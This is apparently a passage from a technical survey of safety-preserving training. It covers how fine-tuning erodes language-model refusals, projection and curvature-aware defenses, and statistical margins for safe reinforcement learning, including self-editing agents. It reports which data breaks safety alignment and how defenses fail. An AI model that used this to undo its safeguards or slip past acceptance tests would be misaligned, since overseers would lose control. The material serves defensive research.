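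### When the sensitive directions rotate

If the safety loss is instead $\tfrac12\lambda(y-\tfrac12kx^2)^2$ with $k=0.1$, the safe weights lie along a curve instead of the straight line $y=0$. At the starting point, the Fisher matrix is the same as before, and $y$ is still the only sensitive direction. Further along the curve, the sensitive direction tilts because $y$ has to rise with $x$ to keep the model safe.

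A fixed projection holds $y$ at zero. When $x$ reaches 2, the safe value of $y$ is 0.2, so the safety loss is $\tfrac12\times100\times0.2^2=2.0$. Unprotected training caused the same loss with the straight line. Recomputing the direction during training reduces the loss.

| Defense | Safety loss at $t=2$, safe weights on a line | Safety loss at $t=2$, safe weights on a curve |
|---|---|---|
| One check at the start, no projection | 2.0 | 0.0002 |
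| Fixed projection at every step | 0 | 2.0 |
| Projection recomputed at $x=1$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Projection recomputed at $x=0.5$, 1 and 1.5 | 0 | 0.125 |

Unprotected training does best on the curve because its drift, $ct^2/2$, matches the curve's bend when $k=c$. This match is a coincidence, but it reveals a gap in the theorem. All three conditions hold with $\gamma=1$, yet the safety loss grows as the eighth power of time, far below the fourth-power lower bound the theorem guarantees.

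The gap comes from the remainder in the quadratic approximation of safety loss. The proof allows this remainder to be of order $t^3$, which for small $t$ is larger than the $t^4$ term that is supposed to dominate. Springer and colleagues subtract the remainder and then drop it. An appendix on rotating directions requires $\gamma$ to be large compared with the speed of rotation, which excludes the example, but the main theorem has no such condition. The fourth power is still the natural rate of growth when the first-order effect is zero, but Springer and colleagues are wrong to describe it as inevitable.

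In real models, the sensitive directions seem to change enough to affect safety. SafeAnchor's safety score fell by 5.1 points when it kept its original directions instead of recomputing them. The version with fixed directions still scored 80.1, compared with 43.6 for ordinary LoRA, so the original directions remained useful through all three subjects.

Recomputing the directions protects the model's current behavior but doesn't undo earlier damage. SafeAnchor's safety score fell by about 2 points with each new subject and was 81.6 after five.

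The strength of the curvature changes too. After Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless examples, the largest Fisher eigenvalue in one part of the last layer had grown 11.2-fold for refusals, but only 1.2-fold for science questions. A Fisher matrix computed before fine-tuning can therefore underestimate the harm from later weight changes, even along a direction it correctly marks as sensitive.

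### Experiments on two small models

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. They then gave each model 520 harmful requests. Another language model rated the responses from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, full | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
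| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected instructions | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
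| Explicitly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Fine-tuning on harmless data often raised harmfulness scores, and raised Qwen's by a lot. LLaMA's scores after LoRA training on SamSum and GSM8K were 1.10, no higher than before, although Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning raised harmfulness. The results for financial and medical advice are weak evidence about harmless data, because those examples teach the model to give bad advice.

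The experiments test two parts of the theory, beginning with low rank. Springer and colleagues used 100 safe responses and randomly compressed the weights to make the calculation feasible. They found that a few eigenvalues dominated in every type of layer.

The second question is whether overlap with the sensitive directions predicts harm. Each model's overlap score is $\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is its weight change and $F$ is the Fisher matrix. This score is twice the estimated safety loss. After full fine-tuning, models trained on the two bad-advice datasets had scores similar to those of models trained on the explicitly harmful one, and models trained on the harmless datasets scored much lower.

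There were two exceptions. Earlier researchers had picked the 100 Alpaca instructions because their gradients resembled those of harmful examples. Fine-tuning on these instructions raised LLaMA's harmfulness to 3.70, but their overlap score did not clearly separate them from harmless data. Springer and colleagues suggest that the reason is noise from the random compression or the variety of topics in Alpaca.

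LoRA was the more serious exception because its overlap scores had no clear relationship with harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, making a Fisher matrix computed before training less reliable. SafeAnchor and GuardSpace both use LoRA, so the theory is harder to apply to them.

Neither test provides evidence for or against the fourth-power law. Springer and colleagues rated harmfulness only after training, so their results don't show how it grew, and they did not measure $\gamma$. An overlap score from the final weights also can't show whether an update overlapped with the sensitive directions from the first step or curved into them later. Measuring safety loss at several early steps could distinguish these cases, since doubling the time should multiply the loss by about 4 in the first case and 16 in the second.

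They call the curvature calculation computationally prohibitive. Computing the full matrix $\nabla g$ is, but the theory needs only the product $(\nabla g)\,g$. Comparing the gradients before and after one very small step gives an estimate of this product and requires only one additional gradient. In the two-variable example, this comparison would have revealed the coming drift immediately.

Guo, Chen and colleagues came closer to testing whether the first gradient is a good guide. They ranked Alpaca's instructions by how much their gradients conflicted with safety and fine-tuned on the 100 with the least conflict. For a Llama model with additional safety training on 256 examples, unsafe responses rose from 0 to 54.2 percent, compared with 83.0 percent for random instructions. A second ranking method gave 61.8 percent. For a model with additional safety training on about 10,000 examples,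 the second method did worse than random selection, with 70.6 percent unsafe responses compared with 63.4 percent.

Choosing data with little initial conflict reduced the damage by about a third at best. This fits the claim that a first-order check is insufficient, but it is not direct evidence of curvature, because data that conflicts little with one reference gradient can still overlap with the Fisher directions.

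### Safety basins

Studies that change the weights at random give a more reassuring impression. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) reports that popular open models have a safety basin, a region around the original weights in which random changes leave safety intact. *AsFT* (2025) defines it formally. Choose two random directions $\hat d_1$ and $\hat d_2$, and let $S$ be the rate at which harmful requests succeed. The basin is the set of pairs $(\alpha,\beta)$, up to some maximum size, for which

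$$S(\theta+\alpha\hat d_1+\beta\hat d_2)\le S_{\text{threshold}}.$$

If safety depended on very few of the billions of directions in weight space, two random directions would almost certainly miss them, and the safety basin would look wide. Its width is therefore weak evidence of how far fine-tuning can safely go, because fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that reduce its loss, not in random ones. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* also found that fine-tuning moves models out of the basin.

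In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied changes to model weights in both random and worst-case directions. Larger models tolerated random changes better, but loss consistently rose steeply in the worst-case directions, and fine-tuning on adversarial data moved the weights almost straight along them. The researchers argue that harmless fine-tuning should preserve earlier abilities if it stays inside the basin, and prove that the basin's size limits the damage from any fine-tuning.

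The two studies disagree about whether basins are specific to safety. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* found no similar basin for knowledge of mathematics, history and policy, but Chen, Wei and colleagues report basins for mathematics and programming as well.

### Whether safety has directions of its own

Projection is useful only if blocking the sensitive directions leaves enough freedom to learn the new task. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. Their candidate directions were those in which safety training had changed the weights most.

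Keeping only the part of a fine-tuning update that lay in the candidate safety-relevant directions made both useful and harmful training more effective than keeping an equal share in random directions. Any change in the candidate directions seems to have a strong effect, whatever its purpose.

They then fine-tuned on a mixture of 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful examples. For the largest Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, this raised mathematics accuracy from 74 to 81 percent and harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a five-point scale. Removing the candidate directions from the update lowered both accuracy and harmfulness. It lowered accuracy more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

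A third test compared the main directions of the weight updates from different kinds of training. If safety had its own directions, the updates from safety training and harmful training should overlap most, because they affect the same behavior in opposite ways. But the harmful update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the safety update.

These results are strong evidence against defenses that get their directions from the difference between a model before and after safety training. Safe LoRA, an earlier method of this kind, ended with a safety score of 61.3 in SafeAnchor's tests. The evidence against Fisher-based projection is weaker because Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues did not use Fisher directions. They also filtered finished updates, whereas projection during training may allow the model to learn the task another way.

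Even then, SafeAnchor's strict projection lowered performance on the new subjects by 4.4 points, which means that part of what the model needed to learn lay in the protected directions. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) proposes another way to preserve safety during fine-tuning, which is to reparameterize the weights (describe them in different coordinates).

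### Curvature-aware defenses

Springer and colleagues call for methods that account for curvature and track the sensitive directions as they change. Existing methods only partly do this.

*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) replaces strict projection with a penalty. Let $h_\ell(x;\theta)$ be the activations of layer $\ell$ on a safety example $x$, and let the columns of $U_\ell$ be the directions in which changes to those activations affect safety. The method adds to the fine-tuning loss a multiple of

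$$\mathbb{E}_x\sum_\ell\big\|\hat F_\ell\odot U_\ell^{\top}\big(h_\ell(x;\theta)-h_\ell(x;\theta_0)\big)\big\|^2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each direction's drift by its own weight. The weights $\hat F_\ell$ are larger for directions with stronger activations, which the method uses as a rough estimate of curvature, and it updates them every 50 steps. Because the penalty compares the model with its original version, it can pull back earlier drift. However, the directions $U_\ell$ stay fixed, so the method adapts to changes in sensitivity but not to rotation.

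Sharpness-aware training instead steers fine-tuning toward regions where the loss is flat. Guo, Chen and colleagues compared one version, ASAM, with LoRA and ordinary full fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses from the Llama model with about 10,000 additional safety examples. That percentage was 0 before fine-tuning.

| Method | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 harmless examples |
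|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 59.6 | 67.6 |
| ASAM | 42.1 | 49.4 |
| LoRA | 11.0 | 31.2 |

LoRA protected refusals better than ASAM even though LoRA does not account for curvature, but LoRA's protection weakened with more data. ASAM favors regions where the fine-tuning loss is flat, and the safety loss can still be steep there.

Repairing the model afterwards is another option. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, start from the fine-tuned weights and make harmful responses less likely while limiting the damage to the new task. Their update is

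$$\Delta=H_{\text{task}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{harm}},$$

where $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the model's loss on harmful examples, and $H_{\text{task}}$ is an estimate of the curvature of the task loss. The inverse makes the update small in directions where the task is sensitive.

The repaired Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe responses to 3.0 percent of 382 harmful requests, compared with 11.0 percent for Safe LoRA and 8.1 percent for SaLoRA, another projection method. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the rates were 1.5 percent after repair and 3.4 percent with SaLoRA.

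The repair also depends on a local approximation. In principle, the update should stay within a trust region where the quadratic estimate of the task loss is accurate. To save computation, Bach and colleagues leave out this constraint and limit the step by scaling it instead.

Repair can work because fine-tuning appears to override refusals without erasing what they depend on. Guo, Chen and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples were enough to bring unsafe responses back to zero. When they copied the last layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one at the first word of the response, the fine-tuned model regained 96.9 percent of its original preference for refusing. Repair helps only if someone notices the damage before people use the model.

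## How to budget for approximation error

Surrogate costs, learned certificates and protected weight directions can all give wrong predictions. An engineer who can roughly estimate the error can aim below the cost limit and keep the difference in reserve, as barrier filters do when they leave room for model error and the time between checks. For a training update, the reserve has to cover several errors at once, and the evidence for some parts of the reserve is much better than for others.

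### The acceptance rule

Let $P$ be the cost that the training program predicts for a new policy $\pi'$. The true cost is

$$J_C(\pi')=P+e_{\text{sample}}+e_{\text{surrogate}}+e_{\text{linear}}+e_{\text{value}}.$$

As in CPO, these errors come from the finite batch of episodes, the surrogate, its linearization and the critic.

Only positive errors are dangerous, since they mean that the true cost is higher than predicted. The rule is therefore to accept an update only if

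$$P+m_{\text{sample}}+m_{\text{surrogate}}+m_{\text{linear}}+m_{\text{value}}\le d,$$

where $d$ is the cost limit and each margin $m$ is an upper limit on the matching error. If all four margins hold, so does the true constraint.

| Error | Can anyone prove a limit on it? | What engineers can do in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Yes, if the episodes are independent and the cost has a known maximum | Estimate it from the spread of the episodes |
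| Surrogate | Yes, but the proven limit usually exceeds any possible cost | Estimate it from past updates |
| Linearization | Seldom necessary | Remove it by evaluating the surrogate itself, as CPO's line search does |
| Value function | No | Compare the critic with recorded costs where there are data, and guess elsewhere |

For the surrogate, *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) notes that an early general bound for policy-gradient methods contained terms that nobody can compute in practice. It also says that TRPO is efficient but "cannot be considered safe".

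Errors from the surrogate and the critic are hard to tell apart, but they grow at different rates. The surrogate's error grows with the square of the step size. The critic's error grows in proportion to the step size, because the prediction multiplies the critic's inaccurate advantage estimates by the change in action probabilities. If halving the step size cuts the measured error to a quarter, the surrogate is the main cause. If the error only halves, the main cause is the critic.

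### A worked budget

Suppose the cost limit is 25 per episode, and an engineer predicts the cost of an update by averaging estimates from 100 episodes. If the single-episode estimates have a standard deviation of 30, the standard error of the average is $30/\sqrt{100}=3$. If the average is roughly normally distributed, the cost is underestimated by more than 2.33 standard errors 1 percent of the time, so a one-sided 99 percent margin for sampling error is about 7.

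Suppose also that in past updates the true cost exceeded the prediction by up to 4, apart from sampling noise. The engineer reserves 4 for the other three errors together. The target is

$$25-7-4=14,$$

and the engineer rejects any update with a predicted cost above 14.

Measuring those past errors takes far more than 100 episodes per batch. With only 100, sampling noise alone gives the difference between the prediction and the later measurement a standard error of about 4.2, which is as large as the error the engineer is trying to measure.

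The margin of 4 is also much less secure than the margin of 7. Even if the next update is like the past ones, its error has a $1/(N+1)$ chance of exceeding the largest of $N$ past errors. It takes 99 past updates to bring that chance down to 1 percent, and even then there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the next 100 errors exceeds the old maximum. In practice, the next update may not be like the past ones, because the policy and the states it visits keep changing.

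The sampling margin holds only if the 100 episodes played no part in choosing the update. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives a simple example. If an algorithm tests two candidate policies on the same data, each with a 1 percent chance of wrongly passing, and returns one that passes, it can be wrong up to 2 percent of the time. An optimizer effectively compares thousands of candidates. The paper therefore uses a fifth of the data to choose one candidate and the rest to test it once.

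### Skewed costs

The normal approximation is least accurate when accidents are rare and costly, which is also when a safety margin matters most. Suppose one episode in 100 ends in an accident with a cost of 3,000, and all other episodes have zero cost. The true average is 30, which is over the limit. A sample of 100 episodes has a 37 percent chance of containing no accident, in which case the estimated cost, the standard deviation and the margin are all zero. A test with a nominal error rate of 1 percent would therefore wrongly accept this policy at least 37 percent of the time.

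Student's t, the usual correction for small samples, does not solve this problem. In simulations for *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021), upper limits based on Student's t failed more often than the intended 5 percent on small samples from a distribution skewed by a long tail of high values. Chen (2008), in *Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, warns that the error can be intolerable even in very large samples if the distribution is skewed enough.

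Hoeffding's inequality avoids the assumption of normality and needs only a known maximum. If an episode can cost anything from 0 to 1,000, as in Safety Gym, its 99 percent margin for 100 episodes is

$$1000\sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{2\times100}}\approx152,$$

which is six times the limit. Getting the margin down to 7 would take about 47,000 episodes.

The Gaffke interval, a newer method, also needs only a known range but loses less precision. According to *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026), Vlassis and Thomas recently proved that it has the promised coverage, and its width approaches that of the normal interval as the sample grows. For outcomes with only two values, it reduces to a standard exact interval. After 100 episodes without an accident, the one-sided version gives an upper bound of 4.5 percent on the accident rate, or 135 on the average cost. The engineer would correctly reject the update,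 but calculating the cost bound requires knowing that an accident could cost 3,000.

### Errors over many updates

A margin that fails 1 percent of the time is adequate for one update but not for a training run. Over 100 independent updates, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. An engineer can therefore keep the chance of any failure over 100 updates to at most 1 percent by allowing each update a 0.01 percent chance.

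That raises the margin from 2.33 to 3.72 standard errors, or from 7 to about 11, and lowers the target from 14 to about 10. This calculation keeps the reserve at 4, although past errors can't justify that figure at such a low failure rate.

Adding up the probabilities across rounds is easy to overlook. Thomas and colleagues originally wrote that the chance of ever accepting a bad policy over $k$ rounds was at most $2\delta$, where $\delta$ is the chance per round. Thomas (2017) corrected this to $k\delta$ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*.

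Collecting more data or taking shorter steps can recover some of the allowance. If the whole error of 4 comes from the surrogate, as assumed in the table, halving the step cuts the error to 1. Halving the step also doubles the number of updates.

| Episodes per update | Updates | Step length | Sampling margin | Margin for other errors | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | Full | 7.0 | 4 | 14.0 |
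| 100 | 100 | Full | 11.2 | 4 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 200 | Half | 11.7 | 1 | 12.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | Full | 3.5 | 4 | 17.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | Full | 1.1 | 4 | 19.9 |

Shorter steps reduce surrogate error but require more updates, which lowers the failure rate allowed for each update. The sampling margin grows very slowly as that rate shrinks, so doubling the number of updates hardly changes it. Shorter steps don't reduce sampling error, which is larger than surrogate error until each update has about a thousand episodes.

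If the length of training is unknown, the engineer can give update $k$ an error allowance of $\delta/[k(k+1)]$, which adds up to $\delta$ over infinitely many updates. With $\delta$ at 1 percent, the hundredth update has an allowance of about one in a million, a sampling margin of 14.3 and a target of 6.7. Few people would trust a normal approximation from 100 episodes that far into the tail.

### Drift through updates that all pass

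Cost can also rise over many updates even when each one correctly passes its test. A rule that lets the cost rise by at most 0.5 per update permits a total rise of 50 over 100 updates. A fixed limit on the cost itself prevents this, but only if engineers measure the cost of each new policy. If they instead add each predicted change to the previous prediction, an average underestimate of 0.3 per update grows to 30 over the same 100 updates.

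*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies this drift in diagnostic software that its makers keep updating. Drug researchers call the drift bio-creep. In one simulation, an update could pass if it improved either sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and lost at most 5 points on the other. Each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the loss alternating between the two. Twenty such approvals would lower both measures by 12.5 points.

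Both measures fell substantially when the test compared each proposal only with the latest approved version. Requiring each proposal to pass against every earlier approved version controlled this drift. For a safety cost, this means keeping the original policy and its measured cost as a permanent standard.

A procedure that strictly controls its total error can use up its error allowance on early tests and have almost none left for later ones, a problem known as alpha-death that Feng and colleagues describe. They instead limit only the errors within a moving window, so the allowance becomes available again as old tests leave the window.

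*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adopts a change to itself only after a test on fresh data, with all tests sharing one error budget of 5 percent. In one experiment, the system tuned a program that calculates integrals, for which Wu and colleagues knew the true effect of every change. With a quick screening on eight problems, it adopted at least one change that brought no improvement in 76.5 percent of 2,000 runs. With the shared budget, it adopted no such changes in any run, and the final success rate rose from 75.8 to 77.7 percent, but this took about 8.9 times as many evaluations.

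However, tests at 5 percent each, without a shared budget, also made no errors in that experiment, at slightly lower cost. In four artificial settings, the shared budget reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4 percent to about 0.2 percent. But nearly all the extra errors made without it were accepted changes that had no effect, and the shared budget led to worse final performance because it rejected more improvements. One small but real improvement had a 29 percent chance of acceptance at the 5 percent level and less than a 5 percent chance at the level left for the tenth test.

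*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) applies similar budgeting to agents that edit their own instructions and settings. The protocol may refuse every change indefinitely. The statistical parts have proofs, but nobody has proved that they are safe together when the agent also chooses which edits to propose.

### Setting a stricter limit

The simplest way to reserve a margin is to train with a cost limit below the real one. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) tried this in Safety Gym to eliminate violations entirely. With a limit of zero, neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian eliminated them, even after training had converged. The paper then tried a negative limit, even though the cost itself can't be negative.

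CPO came close to zero violations at a limit of −0.1 and reached zero at −1.0, but its reward dropped sharply. *AutoCost* explains that a negative limit makes CPO consider only the constraint. This fits CPO's recovery step, which ignores reward, since even a policy with zero cost exceeds a negative limit. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to moderate margins, such as aiming for a cost of 14 when the limit is 25, where CPO could still balance cost against reward.

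PPO-Lagrangian did not benefit from a negative cost limit. He and colleagues suggest that the limit leaves the relative penalty on each update about the same. That explanation seems incomplete, because the Lagrange multiplier rises whenever the cost is above the limit, as it always is when the limit is negative. The multiplier may have risen too slowly to matter within the run.

AutoCost also tested a cost that penalized every step toward a hazard. CPO quickly stopped violating the limit but earned little reward, while PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations and kept a satisfactory reward. A margin that suits one algorithm may therefore fail with another. AutoCost searches for an added cost that works for both, starting from 50 random candidates and keeping the best tenth in each generation. Policies trained with the cost it found had no violations in any of the test environments and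 earned rewards comparable to those earned before. The search has to train both algorithms on every candidate, so it is practical only in a simulator where violations do no harm.

### Pessimistic cost estimates

Training the critic to overestimate danger can also provide a margin. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a critic to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a robot falling over. An extra training term raises the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for recorded actions. Before each step, the agent draws actions from its policy until it finds one whose estimated risk is below a threshold. If none of 100 draws meets the threshold, the agent takes the action with the lowest estimated risk.

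Their main theorem has the same form as the acceptance rule. With high probability, the new policy's chance of failure satisfies

$$J_C(\pi')\le d+\zeta-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the sampling error, $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage, and the last term is the surrogate bound from CPO. If $\Delta$ is large enough to cover both errors, the failure probability stays within $d$.

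The theorem does not provide a usable value for the overestimate. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a radius of 0.01, covering the surrogate term alone requires $\Delta\ge14\varepsilon$. If the new policy adds 0.1 to the failure probability in its worst state, the critic has to overestimate by 1.4, more than the maximum probability of 1. So in practice, the strength of the pessimism is a setting to tune.

On simulated tasks with a maze, a robot arm and a four-legged robot, the method had up to 50 percent fewer failures during training than earlier methods, with similar or better reward. CPO also reached a failure rate near zero, but much later. The allowed failure rate was 3 percent.

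Failures still occurred when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the limit to zero. The critic learns from a signal that is 1 after a failure and 0 otherwise, so the agent has to fail a few times before the critic can predict failure. Its estimates are poor early in training, and making them more pessimistic doesn't make them reliable. The average failure rate fell below the limit after about 500 episodes. A system that can't tolerate those failures needs a critic trained beforehand, in a simulator or on records of past accidents.

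*Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (Wachi, Wei and Sui, 2021) avoids early failures by letting the margin depend on what the agent has observed. The agent senses features of nearby places and calculates a confidence interval for how safe each one is. A place outside sensor range gets a lower limit of zero, so the agent treats it as unsafe. In a Safety Gym test, the agent took no unsafe actions. The guarantee assumes that the agent starts in a place known to be safe and that its movements are predictable. It also assumes that safety depends on the features through a simple formula, and the confidence intervals are wrong if that formula is wrong.

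### Log barriers and learned world models

The Lagrangian methods raise the price of cost only after a violation. A log barrier raises it beforehand. Cost-Efficient Reinforcement Learning (CERL), which As, Krause and Sukhija (2024), in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, introduced, combines such a barrier with a pessimistic cost estimate. It learns several models of the environment from camera images, predicts the policy's cost under each one and uses the highest prediction. In the notation used here, it maximizes

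$$J_R(\pi)+\eta\,\ln\!\Big(d-\max_iJ_C^{(i)}(\pi)\Big),$$

where $J_C^{(i)}$ is the cost under model $i$. The price of one more unit of cost is $\eta$ divided by the remaining allowance. With $\eta=1$, the price is 0.1 when the predicted cost is 10 below the limit, 1 when it is 1 below and 10 when it is 0.1 below. The optimizer also shortens its steps near the limit, so that a single step does not jump across it.

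As and colleagues compared CERL with CPO and with LAMBDA, their group's 2022 algorithm, which also plans with learned models but uses a Lagrangian method. On three Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 25, only CERL stayed within the limit throughout training. The other two took about 1.5 million steps to get within it. LAMBDA earned slightly more reward than CERL on one task by the end, and both outperformed CPO after 5 million steps.

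The comparison with LAMBDA is more informative because CERL and LAMBDA are so similar. As and colleagues think the barrier optimizer caused the difference in results, but CERL also estimates its model uncertainty better, and they did not test the two changes separately.

The evidence that the policies stayed within the cost limit throughout training is also weaker than it sounds. After each round of training, As and colleagues estimated the cost from 10 episodes and reported the median of five runs. If episode costs had a standard deviation of 30, each estimate would have a standard error of 9.5. The median can stay within the limit even when two of the five runs exceed it. The optimizer's guarantee assumes a safe starting policy, smooth dynamics and unbiased gradients, and As and colleagues write that these assumptions are hard to meet in practice. The models can also all fail to predict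 the same danger, as can the five networks in CRABS.

### Comparing the actual change with the predicted one

Once a new policy has run, its measured cost can correct the margin for later updates. Classical trust-region methods for minimizing functions make a similar correction at every step. They divide the actual change in the function by the change the local approximation predicted. Typically, they shrink the trust-region radius if this ratio is below a quarter and may enlarge it if the ratio is above three quarters. They also discard the step if the function hardly improves or gets worse.

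For a safety cost, the ratio is

$$\frac{J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)}{L_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)},$$

and when the surrogate predicts a rise in cost, a value well above 1 is the warning sign. The agent that raised its probability of skipping confirmations from 0.01 to 0.5 has a ratio of about 25. For its first step within the usual trust region, to 0.027, the ratio is about 1.9. A rule based on the ratio would therefore shrink the radius long before the hazard rate came near the limit.

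The ratio measures exactly the surrogate error that CPO's line search can't detect.

The idea is harder to apply to safety than to numerical optimization. An optimizer can evaluate a bad point and go back, but measuring $J_C(\pi')$ means running a policy that may be unsafe. The measurement is also noisy. With the standard deviation of 30 from the worked budget and a predicted rise of 2, measuring the ratio with a standard error of 0.125 would take about 29,000 episodes in each batch. Averaging the difference between actual and predicted cost over many updates is more practical, and it reveals a steady underestimate even when no single comparison does.

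An update can be unsafe even when the ratio is near 1. When the skipping agent moved from 0.13 to 0.1419, the ratio was about 1.05, but the hazard rate still went slightly over the limit. The ratio is useful for setting the radius, but you still need a margin when deciding whether to accept an update.

### Held-out safety tests

Thomas and colleagues' method tests a new policy before anyone runs it. It weights each recorded episode by the full product of its importance ratios, which corrects for both the states the new policy would visit and the actions it would take. This removes the surrogate error completely. The method then calculates a lower bound on the new policy's average score. If the bound is too low, the method returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in place.

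The drawback is a much larger sampling error, as with the product of ratios for a long response. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) notes that such estimates have high variance and fail on problems with many steps. They can work in short tasks. Thomas and colleagues tested a small grid world, a simulated car that must rock its way up a hill, and a model of online advertising built from real data. On the car task, a bound with no false assumptions needed 900 episodes to find an improvement, or 400 with a better way of choosing the candidate. A method based on resampling the data could guarantee improvement with as few as 50 episodes, but its error rate is only approximate. The measured error rates were below 0.6 percent, well within the allowed 5 percent.

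For a rare hazard, the test's result depends heavily on which episodes it weights. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 episodes from the skipping agent at $p=0.01$ and wants to test $p=0.5$. There is a 90 percent chance that the records contain no hazard. In that case, weighting the recorded hazards gives an estimated hazard rate of zero, and the dangerous policy passes. Weighting the episodes without a hazard gives an estimate of about 0.75 for the probability of avoiding one, with a standard error of 0.11, which correctly implies a hazard rate near 0.25. If the records lack some of the heavily weighted safe episodes, this estimate is too low, which makes the test more likely to reject the policy.

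Thomas and colleagues' lower bounds apply to non-negative scores, so they suit the version that weights safe episodes. Their guarantee does not carry over if you simply replace the reward with a cost and calculate an upper bound.

Language models are easier to test, since engineers can generate new responses and read them without sending them to anyone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) uses this for HC-RLHF, the variant of Safe RLHF with a statistical guarantee. HC-RLHF is a Seldonian algorithm, which means it returns a solution only if a test on separate data shows, with a chosen confidence, that the solution meets the safety constraint.

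During training, HC-RLHF adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to the average cost, so that the finished model is likely to pass a later safety test. The test scores the finished model's responses to held-out prompts with the cost model and calculates an upper limit on their average cost. Because the responses come from the finished model itself, the surrogate, the linearization and the critic do not affect the result. The remaining uncertainty comes from sampling error and any fault in the cost model.

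In 30 trials with an allowed failure rate of 10 percent, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, that would happen about 4 percent of the time, so the result is reasonable support for the guarantee. However, every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials provide little evidence that the test would catch an unsafe one. In a second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues ran only one trial at each of five cost limits. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

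The guarantee assumes that the average is normally distributed and that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. It applies to the learned cost model's average score, so if the model rates a clever harmful answer as harmless, the test will pass it with high confidence.

### Staged trials and rollback

The last safeguard is to release a new policy gradually, for instance in a few supervised episodes, then to a small share of users, then to everyone, and to restore the old policy if the cost is too high. A trial measures the true cost in the real environment, so it catches surrogate, critic and linearization errors. If the skipping agent at $p=0.5$ runs for 20 episodes, the chance of seeing no hazard is only 0.3 percent.

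A rule that stops the trial at the first hazard would catch the bad policy after about four episodes, but it would also stop a third of all 20-episode trials of an acceptable policy with a hazard rate of 2 percent. Checking an ordinary statistical test after every episode raises its error rate, because each check is another chance for error. The betting method that certificate monitors use avoids this, and Wu and colleagues use a version of it to decide when they have enough evidence.

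Rollback restores the old policy's weights but does not undo a collision or recall a harmful answer. It also works only if the damage appears during the trial. A policy that slowly wears out a machine or misleads people can pass every stage before anyone sees the effect. Trial users may also differ from later ones, just as the test prompts for HC-RLHF may differ from later prompts.

### Harms too rare to sample

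All these tests can miss rare disasters. Suppose an update passes with a predicted cost of 14, but once in a million episodes it also causes a disaster with a cost of 20 million. These disasters add 20 to the average cost, raising it to 34, well over the limit of 25. A sample of 100 episodes has only a 0.01 percent chance of including one. Without one, the measured standard deviation is still 30, and there is no reason in the data to use a larger margin.

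If a harm does not occur in $n$ episodes, an engineer can conclude with 99 percent confidence that its rate is below about $4.6/n$. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes 4.6 million episodes without the harm. Limiting the chance of a wrong conclusion to 1 percent across all 100 updates of a run requires 9.2 million such episodes per update, or 920 million in total. The acceptance rate of sequence masking has the same weakness, because a small sample can miss rare events.

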